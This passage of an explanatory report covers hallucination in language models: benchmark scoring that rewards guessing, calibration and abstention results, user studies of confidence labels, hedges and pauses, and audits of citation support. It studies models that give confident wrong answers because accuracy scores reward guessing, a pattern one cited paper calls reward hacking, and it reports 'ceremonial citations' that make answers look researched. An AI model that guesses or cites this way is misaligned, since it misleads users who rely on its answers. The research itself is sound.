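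That damage was mostly to the scale of the figures. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, removed nearly all the difference in calibration error. Discrimination (AUROC) changed by no more than 0.016. Preference tuning had made these models resemble the inflated system, whose figures a team can correct if it has labelled answers.

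### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer a broader, two-part explanation for confident falsehoods, and the first part concerns pretraining. They prove that producing valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether an answer is valid. A pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge validity, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model judge an answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

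In the second part, Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't fix this because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and declining has none, so a model scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that some benchmarks are also used directly as training signals.

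The revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the rest. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first. When both models were instructed to always answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score had come from declining to answer.

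The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and take $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and declining earns zero. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when:

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

This simplifies to $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
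|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 | Answer |

A tester can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for declining and none for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison. They also want testers to state the threshold. If testers don't disclose the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to each test, so a cautious model will outscore less cautious ones on only some tests.

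The *Nature* version tests how scoring affects a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it declines. The published scores imply these results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
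| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining every question would have scored higher.

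### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the evidence doesn't isolate why models invent answers. A model may lack the fact, or training may have rewarded guessing, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues do not separate the two empirically. That paper compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard, which makes it plausible that developers neglect such safeguards, but it also doesn't show how much of today's guessing those scores caused.

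*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that no scoring rule can remove the cause of hallucinations. On this view, a language model has only statistical patterns in text and no access to the world, so it cannot detect when its answer has no basis in fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, but argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. An extreme example is a system that answers only from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know".

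Models can detect some of their own errors, though far from perfectly. When Moon's small models had to answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61% of them. When they answered only questions that met a 50% threshold on recalibrated P(True), they answered 46% of questions on average and were right on 71% of those. Incentives can affect whether a model uses this signal.

Moon's other results are more troubling for the remedy, because the models mostly ignored the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

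Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better. The four in the *Nature* study declined more often as the threshold rose, though not often enough. A model may therefore decline often because of how the prompt is worded, and a test has to vary the threshold to find out.

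Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still be too cautious or not cautious enough in ordinary use. They add that the harm from an error depends on the task, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

### Where models stood in 2026

The main public evidence on declining to answer comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company later listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, and then Claude Fable 5.1. In the current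 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score. The last two columns of the table are calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | about 73% |
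| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

These models improved both by answering more questions correctly and by declining a larger share of those they could not. The October 2026 revision removed easy questions, which lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. When Fable 5.2 does not answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines or answers partially.

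Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. The lowest on the current leaderboard is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A product requirement should therefore limit wrong answers and set a minimum for right ones.

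Calibration is harder to track because developers rarely publish it. It is also a poor substitute for a count of wrong answers. The *Nature* version points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A warning on such answers may not be enough, since some users disregard low confidence figures.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward a model during training for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controls the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors, so developers have to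 decide before training how serious an error is.

Training a model to state better confidence figures gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to state its recalibrated P(True) in words. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. This lowered the calibration error, because the original model had stated near-certainty almost every time, but the figures could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, which made these versions similar to the flat system. The same method worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different values and scored above zero at the 75% threshold.

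Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself when to decline, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At thresholds not used in training, its behaviour was inconsistent. It answered 17% of questions at 0.3, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Training on four thresholds mostly corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

Neither version was robust to a small change in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%, and the model trained on four thresholds behaved similarly. The instruction about length removed the caution the models had learned in training, so a team that relies on a model to decline questions should test it with the exact prompt its product uses.

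## What happens when users are shown confidence, warnings or delays

A model's estimate of its own accuracy helps users only if it is displayed and changes what they do. They have to notice it, understand it and have a better option than accepting a doubtful answer. In most experiments, failures at these steps remove part of the benefit.

### What people infer from the wording

Many chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so users must judge them by their text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions with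 four options, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their default style. Participants overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. In the second, the researchers told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Participants' estimates rose and fell with these phrases. To simulate a chatbot that words its doubts accurately, the researchers then kept only the estimates for answers where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence.

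| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Users, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
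| Users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With GPT-3.5, matched wording closed about 70% of the calibration gap between users and the model, and about 65% of the discrimination gap. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, users' calibration error was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with the default wording.

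The original gap may be a different size in current products. All three models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which made the answers less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who expected its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions.

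Longer explanations raised participants' estimates that an answer was correct, but didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare answer with a confidence phrase had about 9. Across the three models, users' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Shortening explanations might therefore reduce unwarranted trust with little downside, at least on questions that users can't check by reading.

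### Confidence labels and percentages

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested more visible signals on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, using a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others had source icons alone or no indicator.

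The confidence marks had little effect on how accurate the answers seemed. On a five-point scale, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correctness made about as little difference, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

None of the indicators reliably changed perceived accuracy or initial trust compared with the plain screenshot. That comparison is weak evidence about confidence marks, because each group that saw them included both high and low marks, whose effects could cancel out. Participants also had no decision to make and could not click on anything, so they had less reason to look closely than someone who needed the answer.

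The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Some of this difference may come from the scale, since trust that starts above the midpoint has more room to fall than to rise. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence mark and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence mark. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious marks may be preferable when people use chatbots to find information.

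Setting confidence marks too cautiously would make them inaccurate, though. If an 85% mark is calibrated, about 15 in 100 answers with that mark will be wrong. Users who lose trust after each of those errors will come to distrust a system that performs as stated. A person who sees only one answer can't tell whether an error was expected or is a sign of bad calibration.

A percentage also needs a definition, because people interviewed earlier in the same project had interpreted percentages in several incompatible ways. Warren and colleagues suggest that products state what the figure represents and what evidence it is based on. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, yet in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. The experiment did not test whether people's trust matched the system's reliability over many answers, so the lower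 trust isn't necessarily a fault.

### When the label is wrong

Labels can have a much larger effect when people have a decision to make. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

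On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five were labelled medium confidence. All participants saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

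Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of labels calibrated, but those labels meet a much stricter standard than calibration as defined earlier. They are high only on right answers and low only on wrong ones, whereas one in five answers given a calibrated 80% figure is still wrong. No real system achieves such perfect discrimination on hard questions. The 20-point gain is therefore a better guide to how much an ideal signal might help on these puzzles than to what a team would gain by recalibrating its figures.

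Misleading labels caused people both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. The researchers divided how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice by how often they resisted it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low label and 0.46 when it had a high one. A similar ratio for rejecting right advice rose from 0.53 with a high label to 5.96 with a low one. Underreliance was therefore the larger problem in this study, which is another reason not to make labels more cautious than the evidence supports.

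Only eight of the 15 high or low labels fitted the advice, which is barely better than chance. Participants followed the labels anyway, and rated advice as more useful when the label was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the label fitted the advice affected these ratings less (2.21 against 2.09), so a product team that relied on user ratings could choose labels that were too confident.

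Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve users' accuracy (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022, cited by Fregosi and colleagues). This could work where people give good advice too little weight. But users could no longer tell from the stated confidence how often the system is right, and *Too Sure for Our Own Good* suggests that they would follow the system when it was wrong.

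### Hedges and where to put them

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and the phrasing affects how users respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024). First-person hedges like the one in that experiment's title reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty worked less well. A team that tests one phrase can't assume a reworded version will have the same effect.

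A single hedge or score covers the whole answer, though some parts of a long answer may be more reliable than others. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested three levels of detail with 192 people, who each judged answers to eight hard medical questions, four answered correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw the answer's words shaded in darker red where the model was less certain. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

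| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed how long they took. Word-level shading made them agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89%, against 83% with no display) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Sensitivity ($d'$, introduced earlier) rose from about 0.9 to 1.0, a small change that could easily be chance. The shading mainly made people more willing to accept answers, possibly because many words are easy to predict even in a false sentence, so most of the text looks safe.

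People checked less when shown the diagram of reasoning steps. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess reliability without outside sources. If so, they were relying on the model's own output instead of an independent check. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because checking did not help much on such hard questions. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

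The results may also depend on the design of the three displays. Each level of detail used a different graphic, and the word-level figures came from token probabilities while the others came from asking the model. The researchers defend this as realistic because products would use these methods, but it means the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the level of detail.

### Why an accurate score may not improve decisions

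Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matched wording made participants better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they had good reason to doubt the model, whose answer was right only 39% of the time in those cases, but their own answer was right only 33% of the time.

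The same problem arises with a perfectly calibrated percentage. Suppose 100 answers are each marked 70% likely to be right, and 70 of them are. The percentage doesn't show which 70. A user who would get 40% right alone should accept all 100. If he instead rejects 30 at random because he expects 30 to be wrong, he will accept 49 right answers and get 12 of the rejected questions right himself. His total falls from 70 to 61, even though he understood the percentage correctly.

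A confidence score improves decisions when it helps the user choose which answers to accept. The sorted system from the first section gave 80 answers at 95% confidence and 20 at 20%. A user who would get half of such questions right alone should accept the first group and answer the second herself, which gives 86 right answers, compared with 80 if she accepts everything. A user who would get only 15% right alone should still accept everything, so the score doesn't change her decision.

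Users can also check an output, even if they don't know the subject. For example, a check might take 15 minutes and catch 80% of errors, while an error that gets through wastes 200 minutes.

| Policy | Time spent checking | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 4,000 minutes | 4,000 minutes |
| Check all 100 answers | 1,500 minutes | 800 minutes | 2,300 minutes |
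| Check only the 20 answers marked 20% | 300 minutes | 1,440 minutes | 1,740 minutes |

The score saves 560 minutes compared with checking every answer. The flat system, which marks every answer 80%, would save nothing. A team that adds a confidence figure should therefore give users a practical way to act on a low figure, such as a quick check or a person to ask.

Users can also do better than the score if they know something the model doesn't. A pharmacist may recognise the one bad dose among ten answers marked 90%. But users' opinions of their own expertise are a poor guide to whether they can do this. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, Steyvers and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.600 among people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and 0.579 among the rest, with no good evidence of a real difference.

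### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Product teams can also try to make users more careful without telling them how likely each answer is to be right. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three such approaches with 400 participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. Another saw uncertain words highlighted. A third saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. A control group saw ordinary advice from GPT-4o.

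Each participant answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice was right half the time on the logic questions. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

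| Version | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | $d'$ | Mistakes per 100 if half the advice is right | Mistakes per 100 if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | 45 | 36.2 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | 36.5 | 30.5 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 43 | 47 |
| Withheld answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 39.5 | 41.5 |

Highlighting and withheld answers significantly reduced overreliance. Both also appeared to increase underreliance, although the increase was not statistically significant. If it is real, these versions would do more harm than good in a product whose advice is usually right, as the last column shows. That column assumes people would behave the same way with a better system, but they might learn to trust it more.

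Whether an intervention is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 90% of the advice is right, following wrong advice does nine units of harm, and rejecting right advice does one. Ordinary advice would cause about 81 units of harm per 100 cases, highlighting 77, withheld answers 71 and the disclaimer 66. All three interventions would be worthwhile, including the two that produce more mistakes.

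The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and it took hardly any extra time. But the evidence for it is weak. The result was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates. Each person also saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message, as they do with repeated false alarms.

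The jar estimates are the clearest case of an intervention reducing one error while increasing another. Any noticeable move towards the advice counted as reliance. Withholding the final number reduced overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised underreliance from 9% to 33%. Participants became less willing to use the advice but no better at judging it, as sensitivity ($d'$) was roughly 0.3 in both cases. They also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone.

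None of the three versions significantly changed final accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, accuracy averaged over all groups rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Participants became more confident after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers to recheck. Highlighting took longer to read than ordinary advice, and participants rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

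### Pauses and counter-arguments

Some designs force users to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied these "cognitive forcing functions", which later researchers cite as an effective way to reduce overreliance. However, delaying every answer also slows down users who would have decided well anyway.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to limit that drawback by intervening only when users' trust in the AI was unusually high or low. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence figure, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

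These ratings helped predict the doctors' next mistake. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. All of them had seen a calibrated confidence figure with each diagnosis, but their general trust still affected individual decisions.

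When trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason report that this reduced overreliance by 10–23% at those moments and improved accuracy by 8–20%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell by 19–36%, so users were not just rejecting more answers, right or wrong. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer, which reduced underreliance by 13–31%. Users had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond to these reasons, so the wait may have contributed to the effect.

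Showing the same material on every problem generally worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust users did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. Constant supporting arguments reduced doctors' accuracy.

The researchers repeated the trust-based version with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group.

| Measure | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
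|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The samples were small, with only 20 doctors per group in the diagnosis study. Comparing only moments of high or low trust can also mislead. An intervention can change how much people trust the AI on later problems, so the two groups' high-trust moments may involve different kinds of users and questions.

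Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses without any added argument, on the science questions. When trust was above 8, users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before deciding. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but a user whose trust stayed high would spend nearly five extra minutes on the 30 problems. Other users saw a 10-second message that the AI was thinking when their trust was low. This did not help, and the message was false because the system did no extra reasoning.

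Participants in this study, and in those by Fregosi and colleagues and Bo and colleagues, had to answer alone before they saw the advice. Bo and colleagues note that this step itself forces people to think. Chatbot users often ask a question because they have no answer of their own, so they may rely on the chatbot more than even the control groups did. The effects of pauses and warnings on such users could be larger or smaller than in these experiments.

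To adapt to trust, a product also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. In the experiment, people reported their trust after every problem and always learned the right answer, neither of which happens in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, using signals such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of either high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A product could instead add a pause when the model's confidence is low or the stakes are high, but these experiments did not test that.

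## Sources and citations

A citation lets users check an answer against a page outside the model, whereas a confidence figure comes from the same model as the answer. The citation helps only if the page supports the claim and someone looks at it.

### How a product makes a cited answer

Most products that cite web pages retrieve pages, write an answer and attach pages to its claims. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced this process in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 questions to a model from each of the four companies.

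Retrieval starts when the model runs a search. GPT-5.3-chat did so for 14% of the 1,000 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training and has no retrieved page to cite. To search, the model turns the question into short queries, which it often refines after the first results come back. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT made about three queries per question, got about 43 results and cited 13% of them.

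The software then gives the model text from the results, along with instructions. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how search products choose what to cite, used instructions meant to resemble those of real products. The model had to search first, use only sources the search returned, and put a source's label after each factual claim. A model writes these labels the same way it writes the rest of the answer, so the labelled page may not contain the claim.

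Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method with citing during writing. A page found afterwards may support the claim, so it can be a useful check, but it played no part in producing the answer. A search for text that resembles the answer can also miss pages that contradict it. If a model wrongly writes that a bridge opened in 1930, searching for that sentence may turn up the one page with the same mistake.

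### What goes wrong at each step

Retrieval can return poor sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives examples such as an eBay listing cited in an answer about Chinese exports and a satirical column used as a factual source. Euronews reported a more serious case in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026). Such citations can pass a test of citation support because the page may contain exactly what the answer claims.

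AI products also differ in the sources they use. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. A manufacturer's page is a good source for a product's dimensions but a poor one for its quality.

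The model can mix retrieved facts with information from its training when it writes the answer. Amani and colleagues found that, in answers that used search, at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the model had cited or retrieved. Another language model rated such claims in ChatGPT's answers 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a source. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

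A model may not cite the evidence for a claim even when that evidence exists. In Amani and colleagues' data, only 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citations directly after them. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited, so a user could not find that evidence by following the links.

When several models work together, citations can get lost as one model passes notes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore distinguishes unsupported claims from supported claims whose citations were never added or were lost along the way. A team can fix missing citations by keeping better records, but it has to change the answer if a claim lacks support.

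Invented links, once a common complaint, made up only 1% to 2% of citations in Amani and colleagues' data. Software can easily test whether a link works, but a working link may lead to a page that doesn't mention the claim.

### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to:

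$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{fully supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{supporting citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the claim's citations together support the whole claim and no single citation does. Recall excludes text that needs no source, such as a question to the user.

Suppose a chatbot makes five claims about an imaginary bridge and cites pages A to E.

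| Claim | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | A | The opening date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 400 metres long and has four lanes | B, C | B gives the length, C the lanes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Harriet Cole designed it | D | The bridge's history, but no designer | No | 0 of 1 |
| It cost £2 million | None | – | No | – |
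| It closed for repairs in 1998 | A, E | Only E mentions the repairs | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%.

A product could easily improve one measure while worsening the other. If the chatbot's only citation were page A for the opening date, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. If it cited all five pages after every claim, recall would stay at 60%, but only 4 of the 25 citations would support their claims, a precision of 16%. The user would then have to search five pages to check each claim.

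Recall and precision measure how much of an answer a user could check by following its links, but not whether its claims are true. The bridge may well have cost £2 million, and page A may have the wrong opening date.

The results also depend on how the tester pairs claims with citations. Suppose a passage has three sentences and only one citation, which comes after the third sentence and supports only that sentence. Liu and colleagues would count one supporting citation out of one, for a precision of 100%, and one supported sentence out of three. Onweller and colleagues also apply a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so they would count three pairs of sentence and citation, two of which fail, and report 33%.

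### What audits have found

Liu and colleagues tested four early AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) on 1,450 questions in early 2023. Human reviewers found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest this was because some systems copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less relevant.

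The EBU and BBC study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to news questions. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, found in 31% of answers. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. One of the broadcasters, Finland's Yle, described many references as "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research.

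The journalists also counted missing sources and unverifiable claims about sources, so these figures measure more than citation support. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, which EBU suggests may have led Gemini to name broadcasters without linking to them. Ordinary users rarely make such a request, so they may see this problem less often.

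Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC audited 14 models in 2026. Each model acted as a deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Software tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
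|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A team that tested only links would choose GPT-5.4, even though the pages it cited supported fewer than half of the claims attached to them. A user who opened a cited page and saw that it was on topic could also be misled.

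Cited pages supported fewer of the models' claims when the models could search more. When GPT-5.4 could make at most 2 tool calls, such as searches, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims, compared with 46% at a limit of 10 calls and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% at 2 calls to 58% at 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine more sources.

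Their method probably makes support look lower than it is. It applies a citation to every uncited sentence before it, which may pair sentences with sources that weren't meant to support them. The relevance judge was also given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down.

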